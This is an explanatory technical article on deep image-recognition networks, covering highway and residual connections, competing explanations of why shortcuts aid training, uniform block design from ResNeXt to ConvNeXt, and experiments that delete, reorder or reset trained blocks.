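H(x) is the output of an ordinary layer. T(x) is a gate, computed from the input with its own weights and bias, that sets how much of each activation comes from H(x) and how much is copied from the input. If the gate's bias starts at −2, T is about 0.12, so at first the layer mostly copies. The gating idea comes from the long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1997 design for processing sequences that uses gates to preserve information over many steps.

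The full paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), compares plain and highway networks of 10 to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 weights per layer in both. The researchers tried 100 settings of the learning rate and other options for each network. The plain networks performed much worse beyond 20 layers, while highway networks with 50 and 100 layers performed about as well as shallow ones. At 100 layers, the highway network's loss was less than a hundredth of the plain network's.

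He and colleagues describe highway networks as "concurrent" work, although they cite them as earlier evidence of degradation. They point out that highway gates have weights and can close, whereas identity shortcuts always pass everything on, and that highway networks had not shown accuracy gains beyond 100 layers. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, from the highway team, see a closer relationship. In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), they note that setting F(x) = T(x) · (H(x) − x) turns the residual formula into the highway formula. Conversely, a highway layer with separate gates for transforming and copying becomes a residual block if both gates are fixed at 1. In *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025), Schmidhuber sets out a timeline of the idea and notes that the century's most cited scientific article is about residual learning.

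The highway network team was the first to train very deep feedforward networks, using gates that let layers copy their input. Kaiming He and colleagues showed that the gates were unnecessary and that added depth could improve accuracy without them. On CIFAR-10, their 32-layer residual network had an error of 7.51% with 0.46 million weights, while a 19-layer highway network had an error of 7.54% with 2.3 million. In their 2016 experiments, highway-style gates also gave a higher error than plain addition (8.70% against 6.61%), though He and colleagues were comparing a rival team's design with their own.

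### Three explanations

Kaiming He and colleagues originally proposed that shortcuts help by making it easy for a block to approximate the identity. As evidence, they found that layers in residual networks generally have weaker outputs than those in plain networks, and that each layer changes the signal less in deeper residual networks. Greff and colleagues argue that to replace a feature with a new one, the branch first has to cancel the old one by outputting −x, which should be at least as hard to learn as copying is for a plain layer. The residual form is therefore an advantage only if blocks mostly preserve their input.

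Residual blocks may make depth usable because they start training close to the identity. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which the last convolution of every branch starts with weights of zero, so that each block begins as an exact identity. With a few other small changes, such networks train without batch normalisation about as fast as standard ones, at least with mini-batches of modest size. Standard residual networks come close to this starting point without special weights, because normalisation gives every branch output about the same variance. The variance of the stream therefore grows steadily, and the i-th block contributes only about 1/i of it.

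A second explanation is that shortcuts improve the gradients. Many papers, including *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), credit shortcuts with preventing vanishing gradients. That is doubtful for the 34-layer plain network, because He and colleagues found that batch normalisation kept its gradients at a healthy size. Even so, the gradients in a deep plain network may "shatter", which *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) describes as becoming noisy and uncorrelated. A step that helps with one image is then a poor guide to what would help with a similar one. The check by He and colleagues would not have detected shattering, because it measured only the size of the gradients.

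*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) proves that depth makes residual networks easier to train if each block stretches small changes to its input in every direction. The paper calls this condition mild, but it seems stricter than that, because a block that weakens a feature shrinks changes in that direction (by half if the branch has a slope of −0.5).

The third explanation is that shortcuts smooth the loss surface, which is the loss viewed as a function of all the weights. If the surface curves sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others, gradient descent must take small steps to cope with the sharp directions, so it moves slowly along the others. If this explanation is right, an optimiser that corrects for curvature should need shortcuts less. Martens and colleagues tested this with K-FAC, which rescales each step using an estimate of the curvature, on 101-layer networks with specially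 prepared starting conditions and no batch normalisation. With K-FAC, most versions trained equally fast with and without shortcuts, though those with ReLU still benefited from them. With ordinary gradient descent, only the networks with shortcuts matched the speed of a standard residual network. These results favour the curvature explanation, but only indirectly, because the researchers did not measure the loss surface.

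The three explanations are compatible, since a block that starts close to the identity also passes gradients back almost unchanged. In *Muon as a Residual Connection*, Huang (2026) lists two more that are still in use: that a residual network behaves like a collection of many shorter paths, and that its blocks act like small time steps in solving a differential equation.

### Training deep networks without shortcuts

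Researchers questioned almost immediately whether shortcuts are essential. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) reports that very deep Inception networks reached competitive accuracy without residual connections, although adding them made training much faster. However, Inception blocks have parallel branches of different depths, so these networks already contained some short routes. Plain networks, which lack these routes, are a harder test. According to Martens and colleagues, researchers in 2018 trained plain networks of up to 10,000 layers on CIFAR-10 by choosing the starting weights carefully, but such networks learn much more slowly than residual ones on ImageNet.

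A deep plain network starts out almost unable to tell images apart. The cosine similarity of two activation vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a wide network with ReLU and suitably scaled random weights, each layer changes the similarity c of two inputs to

C(c) = c + (√(1 − c²) − c · arccos c) / π

Two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and about 0.99 after fifty. By then the output hardly depends on the input, which makes the network hard to train by gradient descent. A shortcut slows the rise in similarity. If a block computes w·x + √(1 − w²)·F(x), the similarity rises only 1 − w² times as much as it would through F alone, or 36% as much for w = 0.8.

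Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, obtained the same effect by changing the activation function. They used a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative activations by a constant instead of setting them to zero. From the depth of the network, they calculated the constant that gives perpendicular inputs a final similarity of 0.9 or 0.95. They also proved that such a plain network transforms similarities at the start of training exactly as a certain kind of residual network does. They then trained plain networks without batch normalisation on ImageNet and compared them with standard residual networks. The table gives top-1 accuracy after 90 and 180 passes through the training images:

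| Layers | Optimiser | Residual, 90 | Plain, 90 | Residual, 180 | Plain, 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | K-FAC | 76.4% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 76.0% |
| 50 | Gradient descent | 76.3% | 71.0% | 76.6% | 72.3% |
| 101 | K-FAC | 77.8% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 75.9% |
| 101 | Gradient descent | 77.9% | 70.0% | 77.6% | 73.8% |

With enough training and a strong optimiser, the 50-layer plain network comes within 0.6 points of the residual one, so shortcuts are not strictly necessary at that depth. The modified activation function makes a large difference. With ordinary ReLU, a 101-layer plain network trained by gradient descent reached only 41.6%, or 43.4% with batch normalisation.

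However, going from 50 to 101 layers improves the residual networks by at least a point in every case, while the plain networks trained with K-FAC get slightly worse. Plain networks trained with gradient descent for 180 passes gain 1.5 points from the extra layers, but remain well behind the residual networks. Careful initialisation makes deep plain networks trainable, but the best plain network in these experiments has 50 layers. Zhang and colleagues report that wider networks narrow the gap further.

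Memory use is a practical reason to keep trying to do without shortcuts. A residual block has to hold its input in memory until the addition, and in the 50-layer network the shortcuts account for about 40% of the memory used by feature maps.

Since 2022, Huang's work on the Muon optimiser has revived the idea that an optimiser can do part of what a shortcut does. Muon replaces each update to a weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix, one that preserves lengths and angles. Huang argues that this helps to preserve information for later layers, much as a shortcut does. In a test with two linear layers, using Muon for the first layer reduced the number of training steps from 13,054 to 11,535. Two linear layers do not suffer from degradation, so the test does not show whether Muon could replace shortcuts in a deep convolutional network.

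## Why designers repeat one block

Most designers of convolutional networks stack copies of one block, although convolution doesn't require layers to be alike. AlexNet's designers chose a filter size and channel count for each of its five convolutions, and someone could in principle do the same for fifty. Xie, Girshick and colleagues (2016) gave the main reason for repetition in *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks*, which is that it leaves fewer settings to choose. They also suspected that it lowers the risk of fitting those settings too closely to one dataset. Repetition also makes networks easier to enlarge and suits both hardware and code.

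### Fewer choices

Suppose a network has 16 blocks and each could use any of 18 internal layouts. Choosing each block's layout separately gives 18¹⁶, or about 10²⁰, possible networks, while using the same layout for every block gives only 18.

Xie and colleagues designed a single template and derived the rest of the network from rules much like VGG's. Their template, ResNeXt, is a bottleneck block whose 3×3 convolution works on 32 separate groups of four channels. Replacing all 16 blocks of the 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) with it cut the top-1 error from 23.9% to 22.2%, with about the same number of weights and operations.

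Repetition also reduces the computation needed for automated design. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) trained a controller network to propose blocks, called cells. They built a small network from each proposal, trained it on CIFAR-10 and used its accuracy to improve the controller. The controller designed only two cells, one that keeps the size of the feature maps and one that halves it. Each cell required 25 decisions about inputs, operations and how to combine them, regardless of the final network's depth. The search took 2,000 GPU-days, compared with 22,400 for an earlier search that did not use this method.

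The researchers then stacked more copies of the best cells to build NASNet, which they trained on ImageNet from random weights. It reached 82.7% top-1 accuracy, matching the best result at the time with 23.8 billion multiply-adds instead of 42.3 billion. A block chosen on small images therefore worked on large ones, which supports the suspicion about overfitting to one dataset. However, every candidate in the search repeated its cells, so the experiment didn't compare them with networks that don't. Sampling cells at random also came within a percentage point or two of the controller's best result on CIFAR-10, so much of the success came from the set of options the researchers had defined. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, counts 10³⁵ architectures in that set, but points out that searching only for a cell makes it hard to find very novel designs.

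Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, tested more directly what uniformity costs. They began with networks of four stages. Each stage had its own number of blocks, channel count, bottleneck ratio (how far the block narrows inside) and group width (the number of channels per group). They sampled 500 such networks of similar computational cost, trained each on ImageNet for ten epochs, or passes through the training images, and recorded the distribution of errors. Then they added restrictions one at a time and sampled again:

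| Added restriction | Free settings | Possible designs | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1.8 · 10¹⁸ | – |
| Same bottleneck ratio in all stages | 13 | 6.8 · 10¹⁶ | almost none |
| Same group width in all stages | 10 | 3.2 · 10¹⁴ | almost none |
| Channels never decrease from stage to stage | 10 | 1.3 · 10¹³ | much lower |
| Blocks per stage never decrease | 10 | 5.5 · 10¹¹ | lower |
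| Channels follow a straight line | 6 | 3.0 · 10⁸ | lower on average than with no restriction |

The last row defines the RegNet family. Its rule first gives block j a provisional channel count

u_j = w₀ + w_a · j

and then rounds s in u_j = w₀ · w_mˢ to a whole number, so that neighbouring blocks share a width. With w₀ = w_a = 48 and w_m = 2, eleven blocks would have provisional widths of 48, 96, 144 and so on up to 528. After rounding, there is one block with 48 channels, one with 96, three with 192 and six with 384. Three numbers and a depth thus determine all the stages.

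Sharing settings between stages did not measurably reduce accuracy. The ranking of the unrestricted, partly restricted and RegNet families stayed the same with more computation, longer training, a fifth stage and other types of block. But even the unrestricted networks had identical blocks within each stage, so the study provides little evidence on whether varying the blocks within a stage would help.

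### Inception: a repeated module tuned by hand

The Inception networks repeat a module but adjust its internal sizes from one copy to the next. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, introduced the module, which sends its input along four parallel paths and stacks their outputs as channels. In the first module of GoogLeNet, the input has 192 channels:

| Path | Output channels |
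|---|---|
| 1×1 convolution | 64 |
| 1×1 convolution to 96 channels, then 3×3 | 128 |
| 1×1 convolution to 16 channels, then 5×5 | 32 |
| Max-pooling, then 1×1 convolution | 32 |

The output has 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 channels. The 1×1 convolutions ahead of the larger filters save most of the computation. On the 5×5 path, they cut the number of weights from 25 · 192 · 32 = 153,600 to 192 · 16 + 25 · 16 · 32 = 15,872.

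Each of GoogLeNet's nine modules needs six channel counts, or 54 in total, and the network uses eight different combinations. Its designers expected features in later layers to spread over larger areas, which called for a growing share of 3×3 and 5×5 filters. They acknowledged that the design needed careful manual work to perform at its best. In a 2015 follow-up paper, Szegedy and colleagues also acknowledged that its complexity made the network harder to change.

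Much of this tuning seems to have been unnecessary for accuracy. The 2014 paper reported that the exact sizes had relatively little influence. According to *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning*, the team had adjusted many of them to balance the load between machines that each held part of the network. When new software removed that constraint, the team used one module for each map size. The top-1 error fell from 21.2% in Inception-v3 to 20.0% in Inception-v4. The newer network was also larger, so the improvement may not have come from uniformity, but uniformity evidently did no serious harm.

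### Rules for making a network larger

A designer who wants a larger version of a repeated design can add blocks, widen them or feed in larger images. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, proposed doing all three together. They multiply the depth by d, the channel counts by w and the image's height and width by r, where

d = α^φ, w = β^φ, r = γ^φ, with α · β² · γ² ≈ 2

The computation grows in proportion to d · w² · r², so each increase of φ by 1 roughly doubles it. A small search gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. With φ = 2, the network has 1.44 times as many layers and 1.21 times as many channels, takes images 1.32 times as wide, and needs 3.7 times the computation.

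Tan and Le compared this compound scaling with changing one dimension at a time, on ResNet-50 and on EfficientNet-B0, a small network they had found by automated search. Every enlarged version needs roughly four times the computation of its baseline:

| Change | EfficientNet-B0, top-1 accuracy | ResNet-50, top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 76.0% |
| 4 times the depth | 79.0% | 78.1% |
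| Twice the channels | 78.9% | 77.7% |
| Twice the resolution | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| All three, by smaller factors | 81.1% | 78.8% |

Scaling depth, width and input resolution together raises EfficientNet-B0's ImageNet accuracy by 2 percentage points more than scaling the best one alone, but the difference is only 0.7 points for ResNet-50. The largest EfficientNet, B7, reached 84.3% with 66 million weights, matching a network with 557 million.

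Radosavovic and colleagues disagreed with parts of the recipe. In the RegNet family, the best networks had about 20 blocks whatever the computational budget, and 224×224 images worked best even for large networks. They also retrained the EfficientNets with a plain 100-epoch procedure. EfficientNet-B5's error rose from the published 16.7% to 21.5%, slightly worse than the 21.2% of the smaller B4. A RegNet that used less computation than B5 reached 20.1%. But at the smallest size, EfficientNet-B0's error was one percentage point lower than the comparable RegNet's. Repetition makes a scaling rule possible, but the best rule depends on the block and the training procedure.

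### Hardware and code

Graphics processors work fastest on large, regular multiplications. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues argued in 2014 that even a hundredfold cut in arithmetic might not make a network faster if it left irregular connections, because memory access would take up the time saved. A ResNeXt block can be described as 32 parallel branches, each with its own small convolutions. Because the branches have the same shape, Xie and colleagues could merge them into three layers, the middle one a grouped convolution, and get the same results faster. Inception's branches have different filter sizes, so they cannot be merged in this way.

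Repeating a block doesn't guarantee speed. EfficientNet-B5 took 504 milliseconds to process 64 images, while a RegNet that does four fifths as much arithmetic took 94. Radosavovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of activations the layers output, since moving them through memory takes time.

Repeating one block also simplifies the code. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the stage depths of a small RegNet as (4, 6) and the channel counts as (32, 80), and a loop can build the stages from these two lists. An Inception network, by contrast, needs separate sizes for the branches of every module.

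### ConvNeXt: changing one decision at a time

By 2021, vision transformers had overtaken convolutional networks on many image tasks. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and combines their information using attention, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the patches' content. One version, the Swin Transformer, limits attention to local windows and arranges its blocks in stages, with feature maps that shrink from one stage to the next, as in convolutional networks.

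Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, asked how much of the gap came from design choices other than attention. They took ResNet-50 and changed it step by step towards Swin-T, the smallest Swin Transformer, but kept convolution throughout:

| Step | Top-1 accuracy | Multiply-adds (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 4.1 |
| Modern training procedure, 300 epochs | 78.8% | 4.1 |
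| 3, 3, 9, 3 blocks per stage instead of 3, 4, 6, 3 | 79.4% | 4.5 |
| 4×4 convolution with stride 4 as the first layer | 79.5% | 4.4 |
| Depthwise 3×3 convolutions | 78.3% | 2.4 |
| Base width of 96 channels instead of 64 | 80.5% | 5.3 |
| Block wide in the middle instead of narrow | 80.6% | 4.6 |
| Depthwise convolution first in the block | 79.9% | 4.1 |
| 7×7 filters | 80.6% | 4.2 |
| GELU, a smoother version of ReLU | 80.6% | 4.2 |
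| One activation function per block | 81.3% | 4.2 |
| One normalisation per block | 81.4% | 4.2 |
| Layer normalisation | 81.5% | 4.5 |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0% | 4.5 |

The final network, ConvNeXt-T, beat Swin-T's 81.3% accuracy with the same amount of computation. Better training accounts for nearly half of the improvement over the original ResNet-50. Most of the other steps changed the block template, so each change applied to all 18 copies. Redesigning a network with 18 different blocks this way would have required many more decisions and experiments.

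The gain from each step depends on the steps before it. Placing the depthwise convolution first lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, but the block is narrow there, so 7×7 filters needed little computation. When Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise on a 200-layer residual network, widening the middle of the block added 0.8 points instead of 0.1, and filters larger than 5×5 brought no further gain. Radosavovic and colleagues found that depthwise convolutions and blocks with a wide middle both increased the error in RegNets. Their networks were smaller and trained for only 25 epochs in that test, which may explain the disagreement.

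In the first stage, a ConvNeXt block takes 96 channels, applies a 7×7 depthwise convolution, expands to 384 channels with a 1×1 convolution, and returns to 96 with another. It has 49 · 96 + 2 · 96 · 384 = 78,432 weights, only 6% of them in the spatial filters. As in pre-activation blocks, no activation function follows the addition. With batch normalisation, modifying an early block would leave later blocks using outdated averages. ConvNeXt avoids this because its layer normalisation computes the mean and variance from the current image, even after training.

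### Convolutional networks in 2025 and 2026

Several recent networks keep ConvNeXt's template. *DINOv3* (2025) presents ConvNeXts trained to imitate a vision transformer with 7 billion weights. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) describes them as having between 29 and 198 million weights and keeping the stages, layer normalisation and wide-middle blocks. *AdaDINO* (2026) builds on ConvNeXt V2, with channel counts that can change while the network is in use, and returns to ReLU because it runs better on small devices. *OverLoCK* (2025) departs further from the usual design by using a coarse overview of the image to compute different filter weights for each position. Its T version reaches 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

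Pure convolutional networks are now competitive with hybrids that also combine information across the image in other ways. *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026) reports 83.9% accuracy for a hybrid with 36.8 million weights, while Liu and colleagues reported 83.1% for a ConvNeXt with 50 million.

Convolution remains attractive on devices with limited computing power, which the DINOv3 ConvNeXts are intended for. These models do slightly worse than ConvNeXts trained on labels on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but much better on unusual images and at tasks that need an output for every part of the picture. For cameras that inspect fabric in factories, *Cost-Aware Vision–Language Model Arbitration for Fabric Structure Recognition* (2026) transfers what a ConvNeXt has learned to a smaller convolutional network. This cuts the processing time on an ordinary processor from 19.8 to 9.3 milliseconds and changes accuracy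 by between −1.5 and +1.2 points on three tasks.

Researchers also use convolutional networks alongside transformers in medical imaging. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) includes a ConvNeXt and vision transformers. *Temporal Pseudo-RGB Encoding for Label-Free Detection of VEEV Infection* (2026) runs ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-T and a vision transformer on images of virus-infected cells. Researchers still study older designs too. *MAPS* (2026) uses synthetic scenes to probe 20 trained networks, from AlexNet to transformers.

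### What equal shapes permit

If a block's output has the same height, width and channel count as its input, the next block can accept either one. Someone can then delete the block, insert a second copy or exchange it for another block of the same stage, and the network still runs. How many units allow this depends on the design:

| Network | Repeated units | Units with equal input and output shapes |
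|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 9 modules | 3 |
| VGG-16 | 13 convolutions | 9 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 blocks | 12 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 18 blocks | 18 |

In ResNet-50, the first block of each stage changes the shape of its input, so only the later blocks in that stage are interchangeable. The third stage has five of these, which can run in 5! = 120 different orders. A matching block from another trained network of the same design would also fit. ConvNeXt changes the shape in separate layers between stages, so all the blocks within a stage are interchangeable.

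When blocks have matching input and output shapes, the network can still run after they are reordered or removed, but its output may change. If one block adds 3 to its input and the next doubles the result, an input of 1 becomes 8. In the reverse order it becomes 5, and without the first block it becomes 2. In a trained network, each block's weights are adapted to the activations it received during training, so the network has to be tested to see whether its predictions are still accurate after such a change.

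## Deleting, reordering and resetting blocks

Ablation means switching off a component of a trained network to see what changes. Experimenters leave the other weights as they are and compare the network's error on test images with that of the intact network. This is easy with a residual block, because discarding the branch output F(x) leaves a block that outputs x. In a plain layer, setting the weights to zero would send the same constants to the next layer for every image, so experimenters remove the layer and connect its neighbours, which requires matching channel counts.

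Deleting a block can make it look more important than it is. Suppose a block adds 5 to one channel for every image. It contributes no information about the image, but deleting it lowers that channel by 5. The error may rise only because the later layers, including the fixed constants in batch normalisation, are fitted to the old values. Replacing the block's output with its average over many images avoids this particular problem.

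Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. Suppose three blocks each add 1 to a channel, and a later layer's output depends only on whether the total exceeds 1.5. Deleting any one block lowers the total to 2 and leaves the output unchanged, but deleting two lowers it to 1 and changes the output.

### Deleting one block, then many

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 110-layer pre-activation network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. They then deleted the branch from each of its 54 blocks, one at a time, without retraining. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network with 128 channels in every layer, so that they could remove any layer.

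Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. In the residual network, most deletions made no noticeable difference, but deleting a block that halves the resolution raised the error modestly, even though the shortcut stayed in place. These blocks open a new stage with more channels, and the shortcut can only copy or linearly mix the old ones, so the branch probably contributes more there. A 200-layer network with 66 blocks gave similar results on ImageNet, with a larger effect at the resolution changes.

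AlexNet lost only about two points when Krizhevsky and colleagues removed a middle layer, but this need not conflict with the VGG result. Most of AlexNet's layers have different channel counts, so the team must have trained the reduced networks from scratch. Layers that learn together from the start can make up for a missing layer, but layers that have already adapted to it cannot.

Veit and colleagues also deleted several blocks at random, and the error rose smoothly with the number of deletions. They describe the loss in performance from ten deletions as slight, but the error rose from about 6% for the intact network to about 20%. With 20 deletions, performance dropped severely.

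In another experiment they swapped random pairs of blocks and measured the disorder with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs still in their original order − pairs now reversed) / all pairs

With five blocks there are ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. As τ fell, the error again rose smoothly. In a plain network, one would expect a layer that receives another layer's input to fail completely. The experiment only swapped blocks with compatible shapes, so every block stayed within its stage. It shows that the order within a stage is somewhat flexible, but it did not test whether a block from the last stage could replace one from the first.

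### A residual network as a collection of paths

To explain these results, Veit and colleagues wrote out the network's output in full. With input x₀ and three blocks whose branches are F₁, F₂ and F₃,

x₁ = x₀ + F₁(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + F₂(x₁) = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀))

x₃ = x₂ + F₃(x₂) = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)) + F₃(x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)))

At each block, the signal can go through the branch or along the shortcut. Three blocks therefore give 2³ = 8 paths from input to output. One path skips every branch, three go through one branch, three go through two, and one goes through all three. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and the number that go through exactly k branches is

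C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

The number of branches a path goes through follows a binomial distribution that peaks at n/2, where n is the number of blocks. The 54-block network has about 1.8 · 10¹⁶ paths. They go through 27 branches on average, and more than 95% of them go through between 19 and 35.

Deleting one block closes the half of the paths that run through its branch. In VGG, deleting a layer breaks the only path there is. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of 2⁵⁴ paths, which is 2⁻¹⁰ or about a thousandth. (The paper gives the factor as roughly 10⁻⁶, which is a slip.) Longer paths are more likely to include a deleted block. After d deletions, the surviving share of the paths through k branches is

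C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

For ten deletions this gives 34% of the paths through five branches, 10% of those through ten and 0.04% of those through 27.

### Whether the paths form an ensemble

An ensemble averages the predictions of separate networks, and its accuracy usually changes smoothly as networks are removed. Because the residual network's error also changed smoothly, Veit and colleagues concluded that its paths behave like an ensemble and don't depend strongly on each other. They note that residual networks are not strictly ensembles.

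The main difficulty is that the branches are non-linear. Splitting two blocks into four separate paths would require

F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)) = F₂(x₀) + F₂(F₁(x₀))

and a branch with a ReLU doesn't satisfy this. If F₂ is simply a ReLU, x₀ = 3 and F₁(x₀) = −2, the left side is ReLU(1) = 1 and the right side is ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. Removing a member of an ensemble leaves the other members' predictions unchanged. Deleting the first block of a residual network changes the input of every later branch, and so changes their outputs too.

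Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, worked out what the paths look like when the non-linearity is taken into account. They multiply each branch by a small number λ and expand the output for an input z as

z + λ · Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² · Σ F′ⱼ(z) Fᵢ(z) + terms in λ³ and higher

The first sum runs over all blocks, and the second over all pairs in which block i comes before block j. The second-order term multiplies the output of Fᵢ by F′ⱼ(z), the slope of the later branch at the original input, rather than feeding that output into Fⱼ.

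For example, if F₁(z) = z, F₂(z) = z², z = 1 and λ = 0.1, the true output is 1.1 + 0.1 · 1.1² = 1.221. The expansion up to second order gives 1 + 0.2 + 0.01 · 2 = 1.220. Replacing the last term with the composed path F₂(F₁(z)) gives 1.210.

Dherin and Munn say their formula confirms the ensemble view, although they call the analogy "not exact" because the paths share weights. The formula also shows that the paths interact, since the second-order term for each pair of blocks combines properties of both. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) likewise splits a two-block network into four paths from input to output, which requires a generalisation of Taylor series because of the non-linearity.

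A simpler explanation fits the deletion results equally well. Each block adds a fairly small term to the residual stream, so deleting one changes the sum only slightly, and the later branches receive almost the input they were trained on. As more blocks are deleted, that input moves further from what the branches were trained on, and the error rises. This explanation also predicts that the error rises smoothly, so the smooth rise is not specific evidence for an ensemble.

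Plain networks can also tolerate some damage to a layer. *Tensor network compressibility of convolutional models* (2024) reports experiments that simplified the weights of one convolution layer at a time. ResNet-50 could lose up to half of the norm, or overall size, of a layer's weights without a significant drop in accuracy, and a four-layer network without shortcuts was about as robust. Removing a whole layer from a plain network is much more drastic, because nothing carries the layer's input forward in a form the next layer can use.

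### Short paths and the vanishing-gradient dispute

Veit and colleagues also measured which paths carry the gradient. They ran a batch of images forward through a trained 54-block network, then chose k blocks at random for the backward pass. They let the gradient pass only through the branches of those k blocks and only along the shortcuts of the others. They repeated this 1,000 times for each k. The gradient at the input shrank roughly exponentially as k increased.

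They then multiplied the average gradient for each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, since each block has two convolutions. These paths make up only 0.45% of all paths. The calculation adds the sizes of the gradients as if they pointed in the same direction. If the gradients partly cancel, the short paths probably account for even more of the total.

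To check whether long paths are needed, the researchers trained a new network using 23 randomly chosen blocks for each mini-batch, so the average path went through 11.5 blocks. The error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% for normal training. Stochastic depth, an existing method that also skips random blocks during training, made a network only slightly less sensitive to deleting blocks after training.

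From these measurements, Veit and colleagues concluded that residual networks avoid the vanishing-gradient problem by providing short paths. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of He and colleagues, whose plain networks got worse with depth even though their gradients were healthy. The measurements show that gradients fade along the long paths inside a residual network, but not that they fade in a plain network, where each layer's output has a different scale relative to its input.

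De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, explain why the long paths fade. At the start of training, the variance of the residual stream is about l at block l, so the normalisation at the start of the branch divides its input by √l. It scales down the gradient on the way back by the same factor, which is 5 at block 25. Applying this rule to all the paths through 54 blocks puts the average contribution to the gradient at about ten blocks, close to the middle of the measured range. (The rule assumes random weights, though, and Veit and colleagues measured a trained network.)

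De and Smith then replaced batch normalisation with a single learned multiplier α at the end of each branch. They trained networks of up to 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10, where d is the number of blocks:

| Method | Accuracy, 100 layers | Accuracy, 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| α starts at 1/√d | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| α starts at 0 | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| α starts at 1 | training failed | training failed |
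| No α, each block's output divided by √2 | 88.9% | training failed |

Dividing by √2 keeps the activations from growing, but leaves the branch as strong as the shortcut. The failures in the last two rows suggest that deep residual networks need branches that start out weak, which favours short paths. This supports Veit and colleagues' account of how residual networks train, but it doesn't explain why plain networks with batch normalisation get worse with depth.

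Shattered gradients are a better candidate. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) proved that in a plain ReLU network with suitable random weights, the gradient keeps its size but the correlation between the gradients for two inputs halves with every layer. After 34 layers the correlation is about 6 · 10⁻¹¹. In residual networks with batch normalisation it falls only in proportion to 1/√L for L layers, and is still about 0.1 after 100. The proof covers fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues leave open how shattering affects training.

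### Resetting weights instead of deleting them

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, replaced a layer's trained weights without removing any layers or retraining the network. In one version of the experiment, they restored the random values the layer had before training. In the other, they drew new random values from the same distribution. They call a layer critical if resetting it ruins the predictions.

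Resetting a layer to its original random weights can have a very different effect from giving it new ones. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, restoring the original weights did serious damage only in the first layer, whereas new random weights in any layer reduced accuracy to chance. The original weights contain nothing learned from the images, but the other layers adapted to them during training, so other random weights can't replace them.

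In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers were critical, but resetting the later ones to their initial weights did little harm. In the earlier study, deleting any layer of a VGG network had reduced accuracy to chance. A late layer can therefore seem essential or almost unnecessary, depending on whether it is deleted or reset.

In residual networks, the critical layers were spread over the whole depth rather than concentrated near the input. Each stage resembled a small VGG network, with its sensitive part at the beginning, where the shortcut changes the shape of its input. The network still worked when many of the later blocks in a stage were reset to their initial random weights or given new ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the shortcut dominates the branch in these blocks. More of these blocks were critical on ImageNet, which is harder than CIFAR-10, especially in small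 networks such as the 18-layer one.

The table gives the error rates for resets to the original random weights, along with two experiments that changed the network before training. The averages and the last two columns concern all blocks except the first of each stage:

| Dataset and layers | Intact | One block reset, average | Blocks kept at random weights throughout training | Blocks removed before training |
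|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 101 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 152 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet, 50 | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet, 101 | 32.78% | 33.84% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet, 152 | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

On ImageNet, resetting one block lowers the accuracy of the 50-layer network by 3.8 points on average, and that of the 152-layer network by only 0.7. This fits He and colleagues' observation that each layer changes the signal less in deeper residual networks. The effect varies widely between blocks, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points in the 50-layer network. The averages also exclude the first block of each stage, where most of the critical layers are.

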